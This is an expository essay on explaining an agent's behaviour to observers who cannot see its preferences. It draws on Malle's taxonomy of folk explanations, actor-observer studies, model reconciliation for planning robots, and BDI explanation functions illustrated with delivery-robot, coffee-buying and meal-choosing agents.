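# Explaining an agent's behaviour to observers who do not know its preferences

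## What an observer sees and what is missing

Explaining an agent's behaviour means giving its reasons for acting. The agent may be a person, a robot or a computer program, and the observer asking for the explanation may be a passenger, a supervisor, a programmer or another machine. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people explain one another, and computer scientists now build systems that answer questions about their own actions. The difficulty in all this work is that an observer can see what an agent did, and often its situation, but not its preferences, and one act usually fits several reasons.

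A delivery robot has to get from the lift of an office building to the post room. Two corridors lead there, one of 40 metres and one of 60, and the robot takes the longer one. An observer standing by the lift can think of at least three reasons. The robot may believe that the short corridor is blocked. It may prefer a quiet route, since the short corridor runs past the canteen. Or it may have a parcel to drop off halfway down the long corridor.

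Any of these accounts for the act completely. They come apart when something changes:

| The robot's only reason | It learns that the short corridor is open | It has no parcel to drop | Builders start drilling in the long corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the short corridor is blocked | Short | Long | Long |
| Prefers a quiet route | Long | Long | Short, if the drilling is louder than the canteen |
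| Has an errand on the way | Long | Short | Long |

An observer who could change one thing at a time would find the reason fairly soon, but most observers see the behaviour only once, and reasons combine. If any one of the three reasons would have been enough, the robot takes the long corridor in seven of the eight combinations of present and absent reasons. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) discuss a similar case in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, in which Bob sees that Alice has come back from Rome with a tan. Either she was in Rome and it was sunny there, or she got the tan some other way, such as at a tanning salon, or both. Bob may know exactly how these causes combine, but five of the eight possible situations still fit what he sees. The table also rests on the assumption that the robot acts sensibly on whatever reason it has. There is a proof that behaviour alone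 cannot determine an agent's preferences without some assumption of this kind.

The *observer* is the person or system that sees the behaviour and asks for the explanation. A *belief* is what the agent takes to be true when it chooses, correctly or not. A *desire* is a goal it is pursuing, such as delivering the parcel. A *preference* ranks one option or outcome above another; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". The psychologist Bertram Malle's classification of explanations has a separate term, *valuing*, for a reason that states a liking or a preference. These terms do not imply that a machine has an inner life, since a robot's belief may be a line in a database and its preference a number in a table of costs.

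The observer's evidence is a *trace*, the recorded sequence of what the agent did. Some traces are much more detailed than others. The one visible from the lift has two entries: the robot came out, and it went down the long corridor. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari use program logs that also record every belief the agent added or dropped, goal it took on and plan it selected. Such a log would include the supposed blockage or the parcel.

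Even a detailed trace of an agent's behaviour might not reveal its preferences. *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) describes agents whose program is an ordered list of plans, each with a condition for its use. The traces include the agent's beliefs before and after each action and the plans it could have used at each choice. But when several plans are usable, the agent by default takes the first in the list. If a robot took the longer of two corridors because that plan came first, such a trace would show that both corridors were open and which one it took. It would not show whether the programmer put that plan first because she wanted a quiet robot or simply happened to write it first.

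### What the observer may not know

"The observer does not know the agent's preferences" is ambiguous. Its most obvious meaning is that the observer does not know which of two options the agent ranks higher. Seeing the agent choose between them once seems enough to learn this, provided that the agent knew both were available and chose by preference.

The observer may instead know that the agent prefers X to Y but not how strongly. A robot that walks 20 extra metres for the sake of quiet shows that it will accept a detour of at least 20 metres. The trip doesn't show whether it would walk 200, which a building manager who is about to close the long corridor would want to know.

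The agent may also have had no preference. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, Sunstein describes a distinction drawn by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. A person chooses only when differences in her preferences settle which option she takes, and otherwise she picks, as with two identical cans of soup. *Randomization vs. Selection* further divides the cases without preference. An agent may judge two options equally valuable, or it may have no judgment about their relative value. The paper's main result is that an agent that always randomises between options it cannot compare may end up in a chain of decisions that loses it money, and that it can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one of the options. An agent that does this is harder for observers to interpret, because it looks much like an agent with a preference.

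A robot that has taken the long corridor every day for a month may prefer it, may have settled on it without having a preference, or may take it because it comes first in a list. An explanation system that answers "I preferred it" whenever two options were open will be wrong in the last two cases.

### Three forms of question

Observers ask why an agent did X, why it did X instead of F, or why it did not do F. The action X is the *fact*, and F, the alternative the observer compares it with, is the *foil*. A question that compares the two is *contrastive*.

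"Why X?" is the widest of these questions. Winikoff takes an explanation of an action to be any earlier choice point where choosing differently would not have led to that action. There are usually many such points, so his method answers with the nearest one and lets the programmer ask "why?" about each answer, back to the initial goal. The robot took the long corridor because it wanted to reach the post room, because the corridor leads there, because nothing stood in the way, and because it preferred the quiet. All of these reasons may be true, but most are useless to someone who watched the robot leave the lift.

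An answer to "Why X instead of F?" needs to give only the reasons that distinguish X from F, the foil. Both corridors lead to the post room, so the answer omits the destination but still mentions that the long corridor is quiet. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes such a question as in effect a filter on the answer to "why X?". (A BDI agent is a program whose behaviour is written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.) Speakers often leave out the foil. Harding and colleagues repeat a well-known example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which can be about Adam or about the apple, depending on which word is stressed. In "Why did you take the long corridor?", the foil could likewise be taking the short corridor, staying by the lift, or leaving the job to another robot. A system that guesses the wrong foil gives a true answer, but not to the question the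 observer meant.

Contrastive questions are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones, such as "what would you have done if the canteen had been closed?" Winikoff distinguishes them by whether the agent actually did the thing in question: a contrastive question is about something it did, compared with an alternative, while a counterfactual question is about something hypothetical that it did not do. The two kinds of question are still useful to each other. An observer who can ask counterfactual questions can fill in the corridor table without any construction work.

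An answer to "Why was F not done?" need not mention X. The short corridor may not have been an *available option*, meaning that the conditions for taking it did not hold when the robot chose. It may have been available but less preferred, or the robot's program may contain no plan that uses it. The foil may even be compatible with the fact. For example, the robot can ring the post-room bell or fail to ring it whichever way it came, so "because I did X" would not explain why it didn't ring the bell. Winikoff gives this question its own formal definition because programmers want to ask why an agent did not do something they expected it to do.

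Each of these questions assumes something the observer can be wrong about. If an observer asks "why did you take the long corridor?" when the robot took the short one, the right reply is "I didn't", in Winikoff's wording.

### Why an act puzzles its observer

Nobody asks why the robot took the short corridor. An act puzzles an observer when the observer's own model of the agent predicts a different one. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give this idea a formal statement for robots that plan. Write $M^R$ for the model the robot plans with, $M^H$ for the human's version of it, $C(\pi, M)$ for the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, and $C^*_M$ for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot owes an explanation when

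$$C(\pi, M^R) = C^*_{M^R} \quad \text{but} \quad C(\pi, M^H) > C^*_{M^H}.$$

In the mental model of the person by the lift, the long corridor costs 60 and the lowest-cost plan costs 40, so the robot's route looks like a mistake. An explanation is then a set of corrections to the person's model, ideally the smallest set that makes the robot's plan the best one in that model too. For example, a robot called Fetch has to fold its arm and lower its body before it drives. This looks pointless to someone who does not know that, and the single correction that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain it.

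The corrections can concern the starting situation, the goals, or what actions require, bring about and cost, and all three reasons for the long corridor fit somewhere on that list. A blockage is a fact about the starting situation. The parcel is a goal. A taste for quiet can go in as a cost, by counting each noisy metre twice, say, so that the short corridor costs 80. Any one of these corrections makes the 60-metre route the cheapest. Chakraborti and colleagues admit only corrections that agree with the robot's actual model, and their system has that model to hand, so it can offer the true one. The observer has no such check. (The system has a gap of its own: it needs the human's model as well, and they assume that someone supplies it.)

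An observer can be wrong about more things than the corridor example suggests. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) includes the agent's beliefs, goals, capabilities and reward function (a numerical statement of what an agent is built or trained to pursue), as well as how much computing the observer can do. One drawing in the paper shows a robot that avoids the straight path to its goal because its arm sticks out and might hit the wall. That would be a fourth reason for taking the long corridor, which the person by the lift had not considered.

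There is some evidence that surprise is what makes people ask for an explanation. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, gave 33 volunteers written scenes about a kitchen robot. In one, the user asks the robot to load the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and the robot opens the dishwasher first because it cannot do so with its hands full. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Explanations that named only the robot's overall goal scored 1.59 out of 5 for usefulness, against 4.38 for those that gave the key circumstances behind the action. That makes sense, since the user set the goal. The sample was small and drawn from universities, and participants reacted to descriptions and a still picture, so the exact multiplier deserves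 little weight.

However, observers sometimes ask for an explanation even when a plan should not surprise them. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a follow-up to the Fetch paper, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) had 27 people judge a rescue robot's routes on maps where rubble blocked some of the paths. Participants asked for explanations less often when the route was the best one on their own map, but even then they asked for one about a third of the time. They lost 5 points for requesting an explanation and 20 for a wrong verdict, which encouraged caution, and the paper also points to the effort of checking a route. The robot's and participants' models differed only in the map, so the study bears on mistaken beliefs and does not test preferences.

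A remark in the same paper shows that an observer can learn more from a robot using a corridor than from a robot avoiding one. If a robot drives through a corridor that the observer thought was full of rubble, the observer can tell without any explanation that there was no rubble, and can correct the map. The observer learns nothing comparable when a robot passes a corridor by, because a blockage, a preference or an errand would explain this equally well.

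An observer who is not surprised may still be wrong about the robot's reasons. If the robot takes the long corridor because it is carrying a parcel, an observer who believes it likes quiet will expect that route and ask nothing. The test compares plans, and two models can produce the same plan for entirely different reasons. The observer's mistake will show when the robot has no parcel and takes a different route.

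### What an agent needs in order to answer

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, set out what a machine would have to do to explain itself properly. They have in mind a robot that carries out a long mission more or less alone and then answers a supervisor's questions, and they require four abilities of it:

- It can explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected of each, and why it selected one over the others.
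- It can report which actions it carried out, in more or less detail as the listener needs, and relate them to its inferences, goals and plans.
- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and even what it would have done in other circumstances.
- It can put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar, whatever its internal format.

To do so, they argue, the agent needs a way to represent its choices and the criteria behind them, an *episodic memory* of what it considered as well as what it did, and a way to retrieve the relevant part of that memory when questioned. The memory matters most for the corridor. A robot that stored only its route is in the same position as the person by the lift and can only reconstruct a reason afterwards.

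Their list mostly covers which option the agent preferred. It does not require the agent to state how strong a preference was, although they expect the records to need numbers as well as symbols. It also does not cover the case where the agent had no reason to favour one option over another and should say so.

Langley and colleagues would judge such an agent partly by how people rate its answers and how much they trust it, and partly by whether people who have talked to it can predict what it will do in new situations. The prediction test is harder to pass with a pleasant falsehood, because someone who has heard "I prefer the quiet" will expect the agent to take the long corridor tomorrow whether or not there is a parcel. In 2017 they knew of no system that met all four requirements.

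## How people explain acts whose reasons they cannot see

Langley and colleagues want a machine to explain itself in terms that people find familiar. Malle has worked out a detailed account of those terms by studying what people say when they explain one another's behaviour. People seldom have anything like a program log to consult. When a colleague who normally drives cycles to the office, anyone who sees her locking her bicycle will have an explanation within seconds, and it may well be wrong.

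Malle classifies explanations first by whether the explainer takes the behaviour to be intentional. People explain an unintentional event, such as slipping on ice, by its causes, much as they would explain why a tree fell. For an intentional act, they can give the agent's reasons, the causal history of those reasons, or an enabling factor. The reasons can be beliefs, desires or valuings.

| Kind of explanation | Example: a colleague cycles to work |
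|---|---|
| Reason (belief) | She thought the car park would be full |
| Reason (desire) | She wants to get fitter |
| Reason (valuing) | She likes cycling better than sitting in traffic |
| Causal history of reasons | She grew up in a family without a car |
| Enabling factor | A neighbour lent her a bicycle |

An enabling factor explains how she managed it. Someone who knows about the loan still doesn't know why she wanted a bicycle.

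Reasons and causal histories are easy to confuse. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) defines reasons as the contents of the mental states in light of which an agent decided to act. Anyone who gives a reason therefore assumes that the agent was aware of it and that it made the act sensible. A simple way to check whether an explanation assumes awareness is to add that the agent was unaware. "She cycled because the car park would be full, though it hadn't occurred to her that it would be" makes no sense. "She cycled because she grew up without a car, though that hadn't occurred to her" does, so her childhood belongs to the causal history.

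The assumption that the act was sensible follows an old pattern of practical reasoning:

1. She wanted to get fitter.
2. She believed that cycling to work would make her fitter.
3. So she decided to cycle to work.

The first two steps would support running to work equally well if she believes that running would also make her fitter. To explain why she cycles, the explainer has to add that she prefers cycling or that something counted against running. The explainer can do this briefly by citing a valuing, an idea that designers of BDI agents have since adopted to express trade-offs between goals.

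### Actors and observers

In 1972 the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own acts by the situation and other people's acts by character. Textbooks still presented this as established when Malle pooled 173 studies of it and found an average difference of between −0.02 and 0.10 standard deviations, which is close to zero.

Malle and colleagues suspected that the division between person and situation was the wrong one. "I yelled at him because he broke the window" and "I yelled at him because it was so hot outside" both mention the situation. But the broken window was the speaker's reason for yelling, while the heat was only part of the background. They ran six studies in which students explained their own and other people's behaviour in their own words, and coders then sorted the answers. In one, 139 students recalled the last time they had tried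 to explain something they had done, and something another person had done. In another, the researchers recorded conversations and picked out the explanations that came up unprompted. Together with three further studies from the same laboratory, the data covered more than 1,300 people and 8,000 explanations. Actors (the people who had performed the act) differed from observers in three ways:

- Actors gave more reasons and fewer causal histories, a gap of 0.69 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.81). In the study of recalled behaviour, actors averaged 1.31 reasons and 0.62 causal histories per intentional act, and observers 0.70 and 1.14.
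- When they gave reasons, actors leaned towards beliefs and observers towards desires (0.40, interval 0.27 to 0.54).
- Actors more often left out the words "I thought". An actor turned on the sprinkler "because the plants were dry", whereas an observer tends to say "because she thought the plants were dry" (0.45, interval 0.28 to 0.62).

It makes sense that observers lean towards desires, because they can often infer a person's goal from her movements or from general knowledge of what people want. Beliefs depend more on how the situation looked to that person, including the options she considered and rejected. Someone watching the delivery robot can easily guess that it wants to reach the post room, but would find it much harder to guess that it believes the short corridor is blocked.

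Observers might give fewer reasons than actors do because they don't know the actor's reasons. They might also not care how the actor comes across. Reasons tend to make a person look thoughtful and in control, while causal histories make her look driven by her background. Malle and colleagues tried to separate these two influences, and the results differ depending on which gap between actors' and observers' explanations is considered.

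Knowing the actor barely changed the gap in reasons. In one study, people explaining an act by someone they knew well gave about the same balance of reasons and causal histories as people explaining a stranger's act. In a better controlled study, 50 students described a conflict with a partner, friend or parent and explained what each side had done. Strangers then listened to the recordings and explained the same acts, and again the balance hardly differed. According to the paper, this is probably because people who are close to someone learn about her upbringing and character as well as her reasons.

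The wish to make the actor look good mattered more. In the last study, students listened to a stranger's story and explained acts from it, and about half of them were told to present that person as positively as possible. Those students gave 1.81 reasons per act, compared with 1.04 from observers without the instruction and 1.79 from actors explaining their own acts. The gap between actors and observers fell by about four-fifths, from 1.03 standard deviations to 0.20. That estimate is fragile because the study had only 29 pairs of students, the difference between the two groups of observers narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.20 compares people who explained different stories. Vanity does not seem to explain why actors give more reasons, since actors told to make themselves look good did not shift towards reasons. Actors may give more reasons because they remember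 what they considered, but the researchers had not yet tested this.

Knowledge of the agent did help observers cite beliefs. People explaining the other side's behaviour in their own conflict averaged 0.98 beliefs and 0.60 desires, while strangers explaining the same acts averaged 0.60 and 0.78. Instructions to portray the agent flatteringly did not change this gap on their own. Knowledge alone may not be enough either, because it made no difference in the study where people chose which acts to explain. Malle and colleagues think observers need both knowledge of the agent and a motive to portray the agent well, but none of their experiments varied the two together.

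The extra reasons that well-disposed strangers gave were guesses that other observers did not bother to make, and should not be read as extra insight. These strangers had heard the same kind of recording as everyone else, and they hedged more of their explanations with a "maybe" or an "I guess" (18 against 11). Thirteen of the 18 hedged explanations were reasons, compared with four of the 11. The researchers counted kinds of explanation and did not check whether an observer's reason was the one the actor had.

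The studies also provide little evidence about preferences. The coders put valuings in a separate category only to keep the comparison between beliefs and desires clean, and the paper reports no results for them. We still don't know how often observers explain an act by a preference, or whether actors do so more often. Another limitation is that all the participants were North American.

### Acts that make no sense

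Only 5% of the explanations in these studies cited a stable trait such as laziness, whereas 44% cited the actor's reasons. But most of the behaviour was ordinary, and the reasons for ordinary behaviour are usually obvious, as when someone hands money to a cashier to pay. Perhaps when an act is strange, people stop looking for reasons and conclude that the agent is odd or comes from a place where people do such things.

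*Grasping for Traits or Reasons?* (Korman and Malle, 2016) examined this possibility, and *Puzzles of Human Behavior* (Korman, 2017) describes the experiments at length. In the first experiment, 70 people recruited online each read four sentences from a set of 16. Some sentences broke the usual order of events (garbage men drop off bags of trash at the end of each driveway). Others included a wrong object (a man starts his car with a hairbrush) or parts that did not fit together at all (a supermarket owner paints her scarecrow magenta). The mildest described an excess (vacationers take six hundred cases of beer to the beach). Participants had to accept each sentence as true and add whatever would make sense of it. Coders then sorted the additions into reasons and causal histories, and marked which causal histories were traits.

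Two arguments gave good reason to expect that people would explain such acts by the person's traits. Theories of attribution hold that an act reveals more about a person the further it departs from what people normally do, so robbing a bank is stronger evidence of dishonesty than lying about one's age. The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe argued that mental states only seem to dominate everyday explanation because shared scripts and norms supply them. If so, when an act fits no script, people should explain it by character, habit and upbringing.

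In four studies, participants overwhelmingly kept explaining acts by giving reasons, even when they could not see what the reasons were. This supports Malle's view that people look for reasons by default, rather than merely reciting them when a familiar script makes them obvious.

Korman's results call for caution for two reasons. The data on ordinary behaviour came from the 732 participants in the six earlier actor and observer studies, who had done somewhat different tasks. In the first experiment, 12 of the 70 people never gave a usable answer, and about 30% of the remaining answers were also unusable because they denied the sentence, repeated it or said what happened next. Stranger sentences produced more of these failures. The count of reasons therefore leaves out many cases in which someone may have looked for a reason and found none.

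The result is a little worrying for an observer who wants to know an agent's real preferences. The people in the sentences did not exist, so no explanation of their acts could be correct, yet participants still came up with reasons. Anyone who can find a reason for putting a hairbrush in an ignition will easily find one for a robot that takes the long corridor, but that ease is no evidence that the reason is right.

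### The same habits applied to robots

People carry these habits over to machines. *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (de Graaf and Malle, 2019) states its conclusion in its title. Malle's classification shows how an explanation could reveal such inferences subtly. If someone says that a robot stopped "because there was a child in the way", the sentence contains no word for a mental state. But it explains the stop only if the robot had registered the child, so the speaker is attributing a belief to the robot without saying "it thought".

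In the kitchen study mentioned above, which linked surprise to wanting an explanation, Wang and colleagues also asked what the explanation should contain. Each participant read at least three of six scenes and rated six possible explanations of the robot's action from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

| The explanation gave | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|
| The unexpected action alone | 1.53 |
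| The robot's overall goal | 1.59 |
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant further action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of current intentions | 3.34 |

These ratings fit the findings on human observers fairly well. Observers are good at inferring desires but poor at inferring beliefs, and the user in the dishwasher scene did not know the robot's belief about its full hands. A longer list of beliefs did worse, presumably because she had to search it for the one that mattered. (The foil was going to the table first. The computer scientist Tim Miller stresses that foils are often left implicit.) None of the six explanations included the robot's preference for one option over another, so the study did not test whether users would find a valuing useful.

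The fitted model allows a rough estimate of how the chance of wanting an explanation rises with surprise. If the model used the surprise ratings as plain numbers from 1 to 5, a user who was not at all surprised had a 42% chance of wanting an explanation, and one at the middle of the scale had an 89% chance. The 120 answers behind the model came from only 33 people, but a standard regression treats them as if they came from 120 different people, so the published interval probably understates the true uncertainty.

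Wang and colleagues turned these results into a procedure for BDI robots. For each action, the robot keeps a set of the actions that the user would expect to come next. If its next action is not in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. A robot that starts with empty sets therefore explains each transition only once, which should spare people a lot of tedious explanation. Each user can have her own sets. However, the sets record which action follows which, but not why. If the robot goes to the dishwasher first on Monday because its hands will be full, and again on Tuesday because somebody has blocked the way to the table, the user gets no explanation on Tuesday and will probably assume Monday's reason.

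### Whether the human terms fit the machine

In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) object that an explanation can be easy to understand and still misdescribe how a machine decided. They are concerned with agents whose program outsiders cannot inspect. Explaining such an agent, they say, becomes anthropomorphism, because the interpreter asks what a person would have been trying to do and attributes that to the machine. The explanation may be inaccurate, and people who rely on it may deceive themselves or come to harm.

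Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, raise a similar objection to after-the-fact interpretations of robots. In an example they borrow from the philosophy of science, one can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that high. Similarly, an account of what a robot wants may fit its behaviour, and even predict it, without describing anything that produced it. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. A robot that drops a cup may have fumbled, or it may have let go in the mistaken belief that someone told it to. The two faults need different repairs, and an observer can't tell them apart without knowing what the robot was trying to do.

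They also describe an incident near Los Angeles in which a bystander to a fight pressed the buttons on a robot patrolling a public boardwalk, hoping to reach the police. The buttons did not call the police, and the robot carried on with its litter patrol. On their account, stating the robot's role and the tasks its designers gave it would explain this better than the natural explanation by preference, that the robot ignored her because it cared more about litter.

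The reply to the objection is that human terms are accurate where the program really contains what they name. The robots that Wang and colleagues model are a good example. Each has a set of beliefs $B$ and a library of plans, and each plan has the form

$$\pi = (\tau, \gamma, \beta),$$

where $\tau$ is the event that triggers the plan, $\gamma$ the condition for using it, and $\beta$ the steps to carry out. The robot can adopt the plan when an event matches $\tau$ and its beliefs make $\gamma$ true, written $B \models \gamma$. Suppose that $\gamma$ for the plan "open the dishwasher first" says that the robot's hands will be full on the way back. Then "it believed that its hands would be full" refers to an entry in $B$ that the program checked, and without that entry the condition would have failed. Arnold and colleagues ask for just this kind of match between an explanation and the robot's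 actual decision process, and they want designers to build robots that make it possible.

Each term in an explanation needs its own justification. If an agent takes the first usable plan in its list, "it believed the corridor was open" may be exactly true while "it preferred the long corridor" is false.

When they cannot inspect an agent's inner workings, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept some risk in attributing intentions to it, because people find such explanations useful, and they try to make the attributions testable. They record the agent's actions, describe each situation in a few simple statements, and count how often the agent takes each action in each situation and where it ends up. They use these counts to build a graph of the agent's behaviour. A person then proposes a desire, such as delivering soup, and the method calculates how far the agent's behaviour at each point supports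 that desire as an explanation. If no proposed desire explains some part of the graph, the person tries to think of another.

The method is better than an untested hunch because a badly chosen desire will get a poor score. But it uses only behaviour, so two desires that lead to the same route, as wanting quiet and wanting parcels can for the delivery robot, could both score well.

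## The coffee-buying agent: answering "why did you do that?"

An interpreter who sees only an agent's behaviour cannot distinguish between two preferences that lead to the same acts. This should be easier for an agent whose designers wrote its preferences into its program, since the agent can look them up. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for a BDI agent to do so. The agent answers "why did you do X?" with a set of *explanatory factors*, most of them beliefs, desires or valuings, the three kinds of reason in Malle's classification.

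In the example, Jo, an academic visiting another university, needs coffee. A kitchen near his colleague Ann's office has a free machine that makes poor coffee and works only with a staff card. Ann keeps a pod machine in her office that makes good coffee. A shop a few buildings away sells better coffee. Jo cares most about quality, then saving money, then distance. He stands in for a software agent with the same options.

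### The goal-plan tree

A goal-plan tree breaks a goal down into sub-goals and finally into actions. Some goals require all of their sub-goals, either in a fixed order or in any order. Others require only one, and these are the agent's choices. Each option at a choice has a condition, which the agent must believe to hold. At the top of Jo's tree is the goal of getting coffee, which is a choice between three options:

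| Option | Condition | Quality | Cost | Distance | Steps, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen coffee | A staff card is available | Bad | None | From the starting point to the kitchen | Get a card, go to the kitchen, get coffee |
| Office coffee | Ann is in her office | Good | None | From the starting point to the office | Go to the office, get a pod, get coffee |
| Shop coffee | The agent has money | Very good | High | From the starting point to the shop | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee |

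To get a staff card, the agent must also choose between its own and a colleague's. Each action has preconditions and results. For example, the agent must be in the kitchen and have a card to get coffee there.

An ordinary BDI program has the conditions and the steps. Winikoff and colleagues add the columns for quality, cost and distance, and a statement of which options the agent prefers given these. The preference can vary with the situation. Jo ranks both office and shop coffee above kitchen coffee, but his choice between the office and the shop depends on how much money he has and where he is.

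### How the explanation function works

The explanation function takes the question, the tree and the trace. It first checks whether the action appears in the trace. If the agent never did it, the function returns $\bot$, a symbol for a question that makes no sense, which amounts to "I didn't". It does not explain why the agent didn't do it.

If the agent did perform the action, the function works down the tree from the top goal. It skips any branch in which the agent had done nothing before the action in question, since such a branch cannot have influenced it. When the function reaches an action, it collects the action's preconditions. A choice takes more work. Suppose that the options have conditions $C_1, \dots, C_n$ and values $V_1, \dots, V_n$, that the agent took option $i$, and that $B$ stands for its beliefs at that moment. The function then collects

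$$\{C_i\} \;\cup\; \{\neg C_j : j \neq i,\ B \not\models C_j\} \;\cup\; \{V_j \prec V_i : j \neq i,\ B \models C_j\}.$$

These are the condition of the chosen option, the failed condition of each unavailable option, and a valuing for each available option that the agent passed over. The notation $V_j \prec V_i$ means that the agent preferred option $i$ to option $j$ in that situation.

Suppose that Ann is out and the agent has both money and access to a card. It goes to the shop, and explains that it had money, that Ann was not in her office, and that it preferred shop coffee to kitchen coffee. If Ann had been in, the agent would have replaced the belief about her with a preference for the shop over her office as well as the kitchen. Someone who only saw the agent leave for the shop could not tell which explanation was correct.

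The conditions describe what the agent believes. If Ann was sitting quietly behind a closed door, "Ann was not in her office" is false but still correctly explains why the agent went elsewhere. The English answer omits "I thought", much as people do when they explain their own actions, so an observer could easily mistake a false belief for a fact.

Winikoff and colleagues then add three further kinds of factor:

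- **Desires.** The function includes the goals above the action in the tree, except those that are choices. "I wanted shop coffee" goes in, but "I wanted coffee" does not, because it is less specific.
- **Preparatory links.** An agent may do one thing so that it can do another later. It gets a pod because the office machine needs one. The function adds a link when the later action depends on the result of the earlier one and can only come after it.
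- **Failed attempts.** Jo sets off for office coffee, but Ann has left for a meeting by the time he arrives, so he cannot get a pod. The failure passes up the tree to the nearest choice, where he takes the shop instead. Asked why, he answers that he has money, that he prefers good coffee to bad, and that he tried to get pod coffee and failed.

The failed attempt matters most to someone who watched Jo walk to Ann's office and straight out again, because they couldn't make sense of the detour without it.

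An agent that starts near the shop can now explain why it paid there. It had money, the shop had the best coffee and quality mattered most to it, it had to pay to get the coffee, and it wanted shop coffee. The time needed to compute this explanation grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

### Bad coffee with money to spare

Winikoff works through a more puzzling case in his 2026 paper. The agent gets its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. Ann was out, but a colleague's card was available and the agent had money for the shop. When someone asks why it got its own card, the answer contains six factors:

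| Factor | Kind | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | The goal above the action |
| It had its own card | Belief | The condition for using that card |
| A staff card was available | Belief | The condition for kitchen coffee |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | The failed condition for office coffee |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | A colleague's card was available |
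| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | The agent had money |

An observer who knows how bad the kitchen coffee is will care most about the last factor, but it gives her almost no information. The function adds this valuing whenever the agent could have gone to the shop but went to the kitchen instead. The observer saw the agent go to the kitchen, so all she can learn from "I preferred it" is that the shop was available. This is useful if she suspected that the agent had no money. If she already knew it had money, she learns nothing and still doesn't know why anyone would prefer the worse coffee.

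The valuing in the answer may also be false, for example if the agent just takes the first usable plan in its list. Winikoff's 2026 version partly solves this by letting designers mark a choice as ordered. The agent then takes the first option whose condition holds, and its answer cites the failed conditions of the earlier options instead of a valuing. This works only if the designers mark their choices correctly, and they have no equivalent mark for an agent that picks at random.

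Winikoff and colleagues address the emptiness by having the agent say what its preference is based on. Their program for putting answers into English compares the options' attributes and considers how important each one is. For the kitchen, the agent can say that it accepted poorer coffee, even though quality is its most important attribute, "because it was cheaper and closer than the other option". The observer now knows that the agent gave up quality for a lower price and a shorter walk, and did not mistake the kitchen coffee for good coffee or have a strange liking for it. The answer also shows that quality does not always come first for this agent, because if it did, the agent would never drink kitchen coffee while it had money for the shop.

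The answer is useful partly because it includes what the agent gave up. Another of the paper's examples does this less well. An agent that starts near the shop and cares equally about quality and price explains that shop coffee is better than the alternatives on quality and distance, but doesn't mention that the shop is the worst of the three options on price.

Even "cheaper and closer" does not tell the observer how the two advantages combined. At least four agents could truthfully give this answer, and they would act differently if the shop changed:

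| What outweighed quality | The shop gives its coffee away for a day | The shop opens a stall beside the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Price alone; distance made no difference | Shop | Kitchen |
| Distance alone; price made no difference | Kitchen | Shop |
| Price and distance together, but neither alone | Shop | Shop |
| Either one would have been enough | Kitchen | Kitchen |

Two counterfactual questions would settle the matter, but the explanation function only handles questions about what the agent actually did.

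A more serious worry about explanations that name attributes is that an agent can give one even when the attributes played no part in its choice. They explain the choice only if the agent used them to make it. Kitchen coffee is cheaper than shop coffee, and shop coffee is better, so a program that chose between them by tossing a coin could cite an advantage for either result. The same is possible whenever the chosen option is better than the alternative on at least one attribute.

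### Where valuings come from

*No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) had already described an agent that does choose in this way, a care robot that picks meals for an elderly user. Its designers start from broad human values studied by psychologists, such as self-enhancement, and translate them into four concrete ones: satisfying the user's desires, protecting their health, protecting their wealth, and sustainability.

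Each value $v$ has a target $T(v)$ and a current state $S(v)$. The state falls over time if nothing is done for that value, rather as a person who has gone without coffee all day wants it more. Each plan has a note of how much it would raise or lower each value's state. The robot looks for the combination of plans that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{v} \mathrm{sal}(v, g) \times \big(\max\{T(v) - S(v),\, 0\}\big)^2$$

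Here $\mathrm{sal}(v, g)$ is the *salience* of the value, or how much it matters to the goal $g$. Because of the square, a value far below its target counts much more than one slightly below it. A value at or above its target does not count.

The robot therefore works out its preference between two meals afresh each time. It may prefer pizza on Monday and a frozen meal on Tuesday, even though its values have not changed, because Monday's pizza used up some of the user's money. An observer who concluded on Monday that the robot prefers pizza would be surprised on Tuesday.

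In one example, the four values are equally salient and all have a target of 100. Their current states are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The table gives the changes that Cranefield and colleagues list for each meal, together with the sum that results from putting them into the formula:

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Sum (lower is better) |
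|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| Pizza from a local shop | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
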